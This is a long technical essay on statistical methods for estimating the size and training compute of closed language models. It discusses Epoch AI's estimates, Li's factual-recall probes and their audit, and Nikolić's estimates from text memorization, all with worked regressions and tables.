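A more serious problem arises when a model's size was estimated from its capability. Suppose 20 open models give a slope of 10 with a standard error of 2.2 and an R² of 0.53. The analyst uses the scores of 20 closed models to read their sizes off this line, then adds them to the data. The closed models all lie exactly on the line, so the slope doesn't change. But if their sizes are as spread out as those of the open models, the standard error falls to 1.1 and R² rises to 0.69. The fit looks much better even though the analyst has learned nothing about the closed models.

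Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of some models about which little else is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score. It checks the results by holding out some scores, and combines the estimates with any information about the developer's hardware. For leading models from 2024, it fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as the Llama 3 family or better. A closed model whose compute is estimated this way will therefore appear roughly that efficient, whatever its real compute.

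Epoch AI warns analysts to exclude compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores when studying how benchmarks depend on compute, and its database records the estimation method so that they can. The same rule makes sense for parameter counts. It is particularly hard to apply to rumoured sizes, because an analyst usually can't find out whether the rumour was based on the model's scores.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

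Even an estimate from independent evidence is only a best guess, and an ordinary regression treats it as exact. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in each unknown size several times, with different plausible values, and fitting the regression to each completed dataset. Suppose five fits give slopes of 9.1, 10.4, 8.7, 10.9 and 9.9, each with a standard error of 1.0. The combined estimate is their average, 9.8. Its variance has two parts:

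total variance = average squared standard error + (1 + 1/m) × variance of the slopes

With m = 5 fits, the total variance is 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.82 = 1.98, so the standard error is 1.4. Filling in one size per model would have given a standard error of 1.0, which ignores the uncertainty about the sizes.

The plausible values should be drawn from the distribution of the true size given both the outside estimate and the model's score. Adding random noise to each estimate instead would make the attenuation worse, lowering the slope in the earlier example from 7.4 to 5.8. Because the draws include the scatter of models around the line, the procedure doesn't treat a guess as a precise observation, even though it uses the score to estimate size. Without any outside information about a closed model's size, the draws rest on the assumption that size and capability are related in closed models as they are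 in open ones.

### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Analysts often get outside evidence from Epoch AI's public database, which covers over 3,700 machine-learning models according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI uses the developer's reported training compute where possible. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the architecture and training data, and if it can't, it estimates them from the hardware used. For example, OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming that training achieved 30% of that speed gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. Typical large runs achieve 30 to 50%, so the true figure could be up to 1.7 times higher.

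Parameter counts are either reported by the developer or calculated from the architecture. Adding up the parameters in each layer of the original transformer gives 210 million, close to the reported 213 million. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model whose developer hasn't described its layers.

Each entry has one of three confidence grades, which Epoch AI redefined as 90% intervals in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The last two columns below show how errors of that size would affect the fit if the true slope were 10 points per decade, assuming that every model in the fit has the same grade and that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

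| Grade | 90% range, either way | Example | Slope if true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 decades | Slope if it is 1 decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | ImageGPT's hardware estimate would qualify | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Likely | 10 times | MedBERT, trained on one chip for a week at unknown precision | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Speculative | 31 times | GPT-4, from second-hand reports of hardware and training time | 2.3 | 5.5 |

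The first row overstates the error for most purposes, because the top grade also includes values that developers reported directly, whose errors are much smaller than threefold. The other two rows are more worrying. A Speculative interval spans from 31 times too low to 31 times too high, nearly a thousandfold range, so a regression that depends on such entries provides little information unless the models differ enormously in scale.

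The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's time horizons against Epoch AI's compute figures and finds that ten times the compute went with tasks about five times longer. If true compute varied by a factor of ten and all the figures had errors of the Likely size, the tasks would really be closer to nine times longer. If some of the figures were estimated from benchmark scores, the fit would also be partly circular.

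Each grade describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so an open-weight model with an exactly known N can get a low grade because its developer did not disclose the number of training tokens. Filtering by grade would throw out good data on N. The entry's notes are a better guide to how reliable N is, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says they describe how Epoch made each estimate.

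### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates against the true figures, but Anthropic gave them a partial check in December 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had also corrected an earlier estimate that was too high. Willison (2025) posted a writer's note that the company had told the writer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model.

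McCandlish gave the direction of the error but not its size, and neither statement identifies the models. The direction matters for a regression on compute because, if the estimates for Claude were four times too high, Anthropic's models would be four times more compute-efficient than they had seemed. Errors that all go in the same direction also violate the attenuation formula's assumption of independence. But lowering every developer's estimates to match would be a mistake, because McCandlish also said, according to IT之家, that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

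Both statements concern compute, which only loosely determines parameter count. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir_Nesov revised a set of guesses about the Claude Opus 4 series in response. The old guess was 3 × 10²⁶ operations of pre-training, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter. The new guess has about a quarter of the compute but only 31% fewer active parameters (450 billion), because it also halves the tokens per parameter to 60.

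Under the formula C ≈ 6ND, the new compute figure would fit 320 billion active parameters at 120 tokens per active parameter, or 650 billion at 29, equally well. Even an exact compute figure would therefore leave the active count uncertain by a factor of two here. It wouldn't narrow down the total count at all, since inactive experts don't add to training compute. Vladimir_Nesov chose between such combinations partly by considering what the model must cost to run.

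### Predicting capability without size

The remaining option is to leave size out and predict one capability from others. Ruan and colleagues did this for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tests, which require a model to act over many steps. They had no compute figures for closed models, so they couldn't separate small models from large ones as usual. Instead, they withheld the top 10% of models on each test, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard.

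They then fitted the other models' agent scores to capability components from seven standard benchmarks. The fit predicted the withheld models' scores accurately, even though those models were more than 10% ahead of any model in the fit. HumanEval, which measures programming, mattered most on both tests. These results support forecasting how a closed model will do on a new test, as long as someone can run it on the standard benchmarks.

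Pre-training loss can serve the same purpose for the few closed models whose developers publish it. 凤凰网 lists the loss and the score on Anthropic's capability index for four Claude models released in 2026 and three internal ones. A straight line fitted to the released models predicts index scores of 179.6, 184.2 and 188.1 for the internal models from August, September and November. Their actual scores were 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The predictions are all about 2 to 4 points too high, possibly because the internal models had received less post-training, but the order and the rough size of the gains are right. All seven models come from one developer and improved over the same few months, so they can't show that the relation would hold elsewhere.

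These forecasts can't be used to determine how large the models are. In the framework of Ruan and colleagues, each family has its own slope and intercept relating capability to compute. Both are unknown for a closed family, so any compute figure will fit the observed capability if the family is efficient or inefficient enough. The analyst can calculate how much compute Llama 2 would have needed to match GPT-4, but not how much GPT-4 used. Efficiency can differ widely even between models whose compute is known. In the earlier MMLU comparison, Phi-2 was about 500 times as efficient as BLOOM.

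## Estimating a closed model's size from the facts it knows

A general capability score is a poor guide to a closed model's size, because developers differ widely in how much capability they get from each parameter. Knowledge of obscure facts may be a better one. Training can make a small model much better at reasoning, but a model can't work out by reasoning that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810. If it gives the right year, it must have stored it in its weights, unless it guessed.

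Bojie Li, chief scientist of Pine AI, turned this idea into a test in April 2026 and used it to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers then audited the work on LessWrong, and their corrections lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion. Pine AI's accompanying toolkit, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), uses the revised scoring. The highest of the three estimates is more than six times the lowest, mostly because of scoring choices that sound minor.

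### How much a parameter can store

A fact with n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits to record. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) used this in *Physics of Language Models* to measure how much knowledge a model can store. They invented millions of people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, one person's details take 16.04 + 7.64 + 8.23 + 6.64 + 8.04, or about 47 bits.

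One study trained models of many sizes on short biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits each model had learned. When each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, capacity levelled off at around 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's width or depth. At that rate, the facts about one person take up about 23 parameters. Capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

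Capacity also grows in proportion to N in other experiments, but the constant differs. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and found 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in transformers trained on random labels.

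Li's method doesn't depend on the uncertain number of bits each parameter can hold. It treats the test's 1,400 questions as a sample. A model that knows a larger share of these facts presumably knows more facts of the same kind, and the method uses models of known size to measure how that share rises with N. The test is too small to set a useful lower limit on size directly. If each parameter holds 2 bits, a model that knows F bits of facts needs at least F/2 parameters, so if each answer takes 10 bits, even a perfect score would imply a minimum of only 7,000 parameters.

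This estimate works only if closed models store roughly as many facts per parameter as open ones, and training data can change that rate a good deal. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies mixed with junk text, at seven junk tokens to each useful one. When each fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. Even when each fact appeared 1,000 times, they stored 1.3 times less than models that saw each fact 100 times without junk. Marking the useful text with a special token cut the 20-fold loss to twofold, and a website's name at the start of each page could act as such a token. Two developers could therefore train equally large models that store quite different amounts of knowledge.

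Rounding a model's weights can also lower its capacity. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding to 8 bits after training didn't reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. Using 4-bit weights doesn't always cause such a loss. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b at about 4 bits per weight, and Li's calibration still gives an estimate of 106 billion parameters, close to the true 117 billion.

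### Seven tiers of questions

Li's questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to extreme obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or an institution. Li wrote the rest by hand or took them from earlier versions of the test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash grades the answers.

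Six landmark models determine the tiers. A question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and into tier 7 if none does. The last column gives the rise in accuracy, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in N among open models.

| Tier | Landmark | Example of a question | Gain per tenfold N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway | 7.2 |
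| 2 | Qwen2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3, 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3, 235 billion | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2.2 |

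Each tier's S-curve covers a different range of model sizes. Small models improve on tier 2 while tier 5 is still out of reach, and large models improve on tier 5 after tier 2 has saturated. Li averages the seven tier scores, and the average of several staggered S-curves is close to a straight line. The overall relation is therefore straight partly because of how Li spaced the landmarks.

The selection of questions also favours larger models. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one missed, about 15% of the candidates, because such questions are probably ambiguous. Some surely are, but the rule would make accuracy rise with size even if the two were unrelated. Suppose two landmarks each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. The smaller one alone will be right on a quarter of the questions, and the rule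 removes these. Of the rest, the smaller model is right on a third and the larger on two thirds.

In this example the gap appears only between the landmarks, since an unrelated third model would still score 50%. Most of Li's calibration models are not landmarks, so the bias in the fitted line is probably modest. The bias does show up in individual scores. With reasoning on, Kimi K2.5, the tier 5 landmark, scores 92% on tier 5, while two later Kimi models of the same size score 81% and 83%. Li leaves Google's Gemini 3 models out of the main table of estimates for the same reason.

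Choosing questions that track size is reasonable when the aim is to measure size, but it makes the fit overstate how closely factual recall in general follows parameter count. The landmarks also can't serve as independent checks. Even if one is left out of the regression, its answers were already used to choose the questions.

### From a score to a size

In the revised version, Li fits a line to 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

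accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159·log₁₀ N

N is in billions, and accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points, and R² is 0.910. Solving for N gives the estimate:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.242)/0.159)

GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584/0.159 = 3.67 and the estimated size is 4,700 billion parameters. One more percentage point of accuracy would multiply the estimate by 10^(0.01/0.159), an increase of about 16%.

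Models scatter around the fitted line, and dividing the scatter in accuracy by the line's slope gives the error in estimated size. Li's 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to about 8 points of accuracy. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Asking more questions would barely narrow the interval, because the sampling error in GPT-5.5's score is about 0.7 points. Nearly all the width comes from real differences between models of the same size.

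Comparisons between models are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 75.1% with its reasoning mode on, which gives an estimate of 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times higher, but if the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, the probability that GPT-5.5 is the larger model is only about 86%.

An analyst could also regress size on accuracy directly instead of inverting the line, which gives a different answer whenever R² is below 1. Inverting Li's line gives a slope of 1/0.159 = 6.3 factors of ten in size per 100 points of accuracy. The direct regression's slope is that figure times R², or 5.7. The calibration models average about 50% accuracy, and for a model 30 points above that average, the direct regression lowers the size estimate by a factor of 10^(0.30 × 0.57), or about 1.5. GPT-5.5 is about that far above the average, so its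 estimate would drop from 4.7 to about 3.1 trillion parameters.

Direct regression is the better choice if the unknown model is a random draw from the same population as the calibration models, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average size. Leading closed models are hardly a random draw from the open ones and are probably larger than most of them, so Li's inversion is reasonable here. But the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 1.5, and the choice between them depends entirely on what one assumes about the unknown model.

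To test the calibration, Li left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of the predictions within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. This test is fairly easy because the fit usually still includes other models from the same family, sometimes even the same weights with a different reasoning setting.

Li also excluded open models that refused too many questions or whose post-training had damaged their recall. The full results cover about 100 open models of known size, and for roughly one in seven, the fitted line's size estimate is off by a factor of more than 3.2. The estimate is 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3, which has 405 billion, and 1.5 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion. The real uncertainty for closed models is wider than the stated interval because nobody outside the developer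 can check whether an estimate is this far off.

### Total parameters, not active ones

The estimate refers to total parameters. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the calibration, the total count predicts accuracy with an R² of 0.67 and the active count with an R² of 0.41. The auditors pointed out that part of this gap arises because most of the active counts lie between about 10 and 40 billion, and a narrow range lowers R² even when the relation is real. In the original data, the median error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones, a smaller difference than the R² values suggest.

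Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that factual recall depends on total parameter count. *Mixture of Parrots* trained models on invented phone books and recorded the largest book from which each could recall over 90% of the numbers. MoE models matched dense models with the same total parameter count, even when each token used only 2 of 64 experts. An MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times that many parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a 32-expert model stored only 1.3 times less than a dense model of equal total size, while using 8.8% of its parameters per token.

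In Li's data, MoE models instead score 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size, perhaps because they are newer and had more training. Because the MoE models are also larger, fitting both groups together gives a steeper slope (15.9) than fitting dense models (15.1) or MoE models (14.5) alone. Using the MoE line would raise the GPT-5.5 estimate to 5.5 trillion parameters. Li kept the combined line because the MoE line was no more accurate on open MoE models of known size.

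### No sign of a trend over time

Newer models do better at the same size, which is a serious problem for most attempts to infer size from a score. Li tested whether this also applies to factual recall by adding release month to the regression for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The Densing Law, under which the parameters needed for a given score halve every few months, predicts 1.29 points a month.

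Li ran the same regression on developers' published scores for four other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log N | R² of Li's test, same models | Rise at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

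Scores on benchmarks that depend more on reasoning rise faster over time at a fixed size and follow N less closely. A line fitted to GPQA scores from one year would badly overestimate the sizes of the next year's models. SimpleQA behaves like Li's test, though the comparison includes only ten models. Li's test also has an advantage in the R² columns because its questions were selected partly for how well they track size.

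The time result held up best in the audit. The auditors repeated the regression with a separate intercept for each developer, then for each family, and also without the landmark models and the reasoning variants. In every version, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, far below the Densing Law's prediction.

Even a small trend could affect size estimates. At Li's central value of 0.13 points a month, a model would recall as much as one 1.3 times larger released a year earlier. At the top of the interval, the factor would be 1.8. The data rule out the rapid improvement seen on reasoning tests, but a 2023 model and a 2026 model of equal size may still differ in how much they recall.

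### What the audit found

The original version of the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so that a model gained nothing by guessing. Li's paper stated that tier scores could fall below zero, but the auditors found that the code set every negative tier score to zero, which changed the results substantially.

Suppose a small model answers 5% of the questions in a hard tier correctly and 60% wrongly, and declines the rest. Its score is 5 − 60 = −55%, which the code would record as 0. If this happens on three of the seven tiers, the floor raises the model's overall score by 24 points. Large models gain much less from the floor because they answer more questions correctly, so it narrows the gap between small and large models and flattens the fitted line.

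A flatter fitted line gives larger estimates at the top of the range. With the floor, accuracy rose by 14.7 points per tenfold increase in N, so each extra point implied a model 17% larger. Without the floor, the slope was about 28 points, and each extra point implied a model only 9% larger. Removing the floor cut R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7.

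The auditors also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two established researchers. Some Wikidata questions used a place or institution name that could refer to any of several. Another asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but the accepted answer had changed after better surveys. Most of the faulty questions were in the harder tiers, where the largest models differ most.

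With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line wasn't clearly better for models of known size. Its estimate for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, was slightly further from the true size, at 564 billion instead of 589 billion. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion, went from three times too large to a third too small. The auditors warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5. They considered the underlying idea sound, but took the change as evidence that the estimates depended too much on methodological choices.

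### Li's reply and the choice of scoring rule

Li accepted the criticism. Li had produced the paper, code, data and website in about four days with AI agents, and nobody else had reviewed them. Li also published estimates under other scoring rules, which show how much the estimated size depends on the rule. Sizes are in trillions of parameters.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R², all open models | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | R², MoE models only | GPT-5.5, MoE models only |
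|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no effect | 0.908 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.673 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.777 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.878 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.826 | 4.2 |
| 1 | yes (original) | 0.917 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 0.792 | 7.8 |
| 1 | no | 0.784 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.802 | 2.6 |

The original estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters was for GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, so it differs from the 8.8 trillion here. Li conceded that the spread was too wide to honestly report a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

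Li chose the original scoring rule to maximize R² on the open models, but the table shows that the best-fitting rule depends on which open models are included. A penalty of 0.5 with the floor fits best across all of them and puts GPT-5.5 at 8.3 trillion parameters. If only the MoE models are used, the same penalty fits best without the floor, and the estimate halves to 4.2 trillion.

Most of the calibration models are far smaller than GPT-5.5, so two scoring rules can fit them almost equally well and still give lines that diverge at larger sizes. The rules also treat guessing and refusing differently, and closed models may guess or refuse more than open ones do, so a fit to open models can't show which rule scores the closed ones correctly. Fitting the line to small open models and predicting the largest open ones would test the extrapolation, but it couldn't settle how to score refusals.

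In the revision, Li removed 89 faulty questions and dropped the penalty, which also makes the floor irrelevant. The new rule fits slightly worse than some alternatives, such as a penalty of 0.25 with the floor, which has an R² of 0.936 and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.1 trillion parameters. Li argues that a rule with nothing to adjust is better because nobody can tune it towards a desired answer. That is a good reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

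The estimate without a penalty also changed between the reply and the revision, from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion. Li reports that removing the faulty questions moved the leading models' estimates by less than 5%, so most of the change must have another cause, perhaps the different set of calibration models. The line in Pine AI's toolkit has a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218, close to the paper's 0.159 and 0.242. But at GPT-5.5's accuracy of 82.6%, the toolkit's line gives about 12 trillion parameters, while the paper's gives 4.7 trillion. The two lines may belong to different versions of the scores, in which case it would be a mistake to combine one version's line with the other's accuracies.

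### Refusals and reasoning modes

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that answers wrongly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP*, a database entry with individual answers from 170 test subjects, also counts refusals as wrong. This lowers the size estimates for cautious models, and Anthropic's are among the most cautious.

The Claude Opus series shows the effect. Without reasoning, Li's line puts Opus 4.5 at 892 billion parameters, Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to the later models' much higher refusal rates, and doesn't take it as evidence that Anthropic's models shrank. The effect is clearer in two earlier models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused 15% of the tier 5 questions, and Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 85%. Their overall scores were 72.6% and 51.1%, which correspond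 to a 22-fold difference in estimated size.

A penalty shifts the estimates the other way, because models that guess lose more points than models that refuse. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never declines a question, is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters with no penalty, about four times the estimate for Opus 4.7. With a penalty of 1 and the floor, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion. Even the ranking of two developers' models can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

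Li describes the estimates for models that refuse heavily as lower bounds, which is correct if refusals are the only source of error. If Sonnet 4 knew every tier 5 fact that it declined to give, its overall score would be 12 points higher and its estimated size nearly six times larger. But the estimate for a model that refuses heavily could still be too high, because a developer who trains on more encyclopedic text may fit more facts into the same number of parameters.

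Reasoning before answering can change a model's score without changing its parameter count. Across 30 models tested both ways, it raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, with individual changes from −11.0 to +17.3. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 56.1% without reasoning and 70.7% with it, which raises its estimated size from about 100 billion to 847 billion parameters. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact or make it more likely to attempt an answer. Li's main table uses the higher score for each model. This is sensible if the aim is to measure everything a model can recall, but it favours models that Li tested in both modes.

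Developers could also change the result deliberately. A model would look smaller if it were trained to decline obscure questions. Training it on the published questions would easily make it look larger, because the answers take up so little space. Pine AI provides notes on how easily an operator could do this, and a newer version of the estimator that reports a range for refusals and keeps some questions private.

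### Above a trillion parameters

The estimates are least reliable for the largest models. Li counts only two calibration anchors above about 1 trillion parameters: the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models, at roughly 1 trillion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 1.6 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an unreliable reference point for the fit. With reasoning, it scores 77.3%, and the fitted line estimates its size at 2.2 trillion parameters. Without reasoning, it scores 60.1%, and the estimate drops to 181 billion, a ninth of its true size. Few models in the fit are that large, so how an analyst treats this one can noticeably change the slope used for every larger model.

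The standard formula for a prediction interval barely accounts for this problem. It includes uncertainty in the slope, which at GPT-5.5's estimated size would widen the interval only from a factor of 3.2 to about 3.3. But it assumes the line stays straight, and there are no open models of that size to test this assumption.

The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because it reaches 100% accuracy at about 58 trillion parameters. GPT-5.5 answers at least 95% of the questions in each of the first five tiers, so nearly all its room for improvement is in tier 6, where it scores 67%, and tier 7, where it scores 20%. If accuracy has started to level off by GPT-5.5's overall score, the line gives too low an estimate of the model's size. If tier 6 scores instead rise steeply above 1 trillion parameters, as tier 4 scores do for smaller models, the estimate is too high. Knowing the size of tier 6's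 landmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would help locate that rise, but Google hasn't disclosed it.

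## Checking size estimates against other methods and disclosed figures

Researchers can check a model's estimated size against estimates based on different evidence and, for some xAI models, against sizes the company has stated. Two independent methods agree to within a factor of three for several closed models, but for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the estimate from factual recall is 18 times higher than one based on memorized books.

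### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nearly every developer's training data contains *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution many times over. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (May 2026), Ivica Nikolić reasons that differences in how well models remember such texts should therefore mostly reflect the models' sizes.

The test uses 37 famous texts. The model has to predict the next word after a run of consecutive words, with six run lengths from 4 to 24 words and 100 random places in each text for each length. Each question has five wordings, and the model gets the point if any of its five answers is right. Four obscure recent texts provide a baseline for how well the model predicts writing it hasn't memorized. The test records the accuracy and the accuracy minus this baseline for each text and length, which gives 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers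 per model.

The first principal component reduces these to a single index, z. Regressing log size on z for 19 dense open models gives

N̂ = 41.2·e^(0.62z)

with N̂ in billions. Raising z by 1 multiplies the estimated size by 1.86. The fit has an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić left out each model in turn, all 19 predictions were within a factor of two of the true size.

That check is easier than it looks because several of the models are closely related. The two largest, at 405 billion parameters, are both Nous Research's fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The next largest has 124 billion, so above that size the curve depends on a single pre-trained model.

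The method also relies on an observed link between recall and size, not on a storage limit. The 37 texts total a few million words, which at 2 bits per parameter would fit into tens of millions of parameters, and the smallest model in the fit has 8 billion. A developer could weaken the link by training on the classics more or less often.

To check whether models had similar exposure to the texts, Nikolić ranked the texts by accuracy for each of 56 models. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts. This only partly supports similar exposure, because models would also agree on the ranking if some texts were easier to predict. And if one developer repeated all the classics ten times as often as its competitors, its model could produce the same ranking with higher accuracy on every text.

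A second procedure compares models in pairs. For each text, it averages the accuracy gap between the two models over the six lengths. If neither model were better, each gap would be equally likely to favour either one, so the procedure flips the signs of the gaps in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed total. Among the 19 dense models, about 91% of its findings that one model was larger were correct, and it detected 87% of the pairs in which one really was larger.

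### Lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models

Because the calibration models are all dense, Nikolić reports only a lower bound for MoE models and for closed models, which may be MoE. The bound is half the point estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats in the pairwise test, whichever is higher. Nikolić tried the bound on 16 open MoE models. Six of them appear below, with sizes in billions of parameters.

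| Model | Listed total | Point estimate | Lower bound | Bound as share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 667 | 405 | 40 |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 | 198 | 111 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670 | 434 | 405 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 | 118 | 111 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 156 | 111 | 28 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 302 | 151 | 86 |

The 16 bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed sizes, so no fixed multiplier can turn a bound into an estimate.

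The 86% case is doubtful. The listed 176 billion parameters is 8 × 22 billion, which counts the attention layers once per expert even though the experts share them. Mistral gives a total of 141 billion for Mixtral 8x22B, the model that WizardLM-2 builds on. The bound of 151 billion is 7% too high for that total, so the tightest valid bound is DeepSeek's 60%.

This matters because the bound depends on the argument that an MoE model can't predict text better than a dense model with the same total parameter count. That is plausible if both models are trained equally well, but a well-trained MoE model could still beat an older dense model of the same size. The point estimate for WizardLM-2 is about twice its true total parameter count.

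The other 15 point estimates are all too low, and the median over all 16 is 43% of the true total. Six of the models have names that give both the active and total parameter counts, such as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and in each case the estimate falls between the two. Inactive experts raise the estimate less on this test than on a test of isolated facts, possibly because predicting the next word of a novel takes general language skill as well as memory.

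### Two answers for GPT-4.1

The table compares the method's size estimates for closed models, in billions of parameters, with estimates from factual recall. The recall estimates come from the revised calibration in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Those for GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were calculated by putting the models' accuracies into the calibration's fitted line.

| Model | Lower bound, famous texts | Point estimate, famous texts | Factual recall (90% interval) |
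|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 111 | 139 | 390 (122–1,250) |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 (677–6,900) |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 (334–3,400) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,600 (503–5,100) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 563 | 766 (240–2,500) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 572 | 49 (15–157) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 | 28 (9–88) |

A lower bound of 111 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 is consistent with an estimate of 2.2 trillion. The bound is the size of Command A, a dense model from Cohere that GPT-4.1 clearly beat. GPT-4.1 did not clearly beat the next model up in size, which has 124 billion parameters, but that isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 is smaller. Four open MoE models have the same lower bound, though their actual sizes are between 397 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

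For the same reason, the identical bounds for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are weak evidence that the three are the same size. MiMo-V2-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick also share a bound, although one is two and a half times the size of the other. Nikolić, however, interprets the match between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing parameter counts.

The point estimates are harder to reconcile. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-4.1 is an MoE model. If it is, the dense curve probably underestimates its size, and dividing the 122 billion estimate by the median ratio of 0.43 gives about 280 billion. Even the largest correction among the 16 open models, for MiMo-V2-Pro, gives only about 620 billion, just below the factual-recall interval. If the true size were 600 or 700 billion, both methods' errors would be at the extreme of what they have shown on models of known size.

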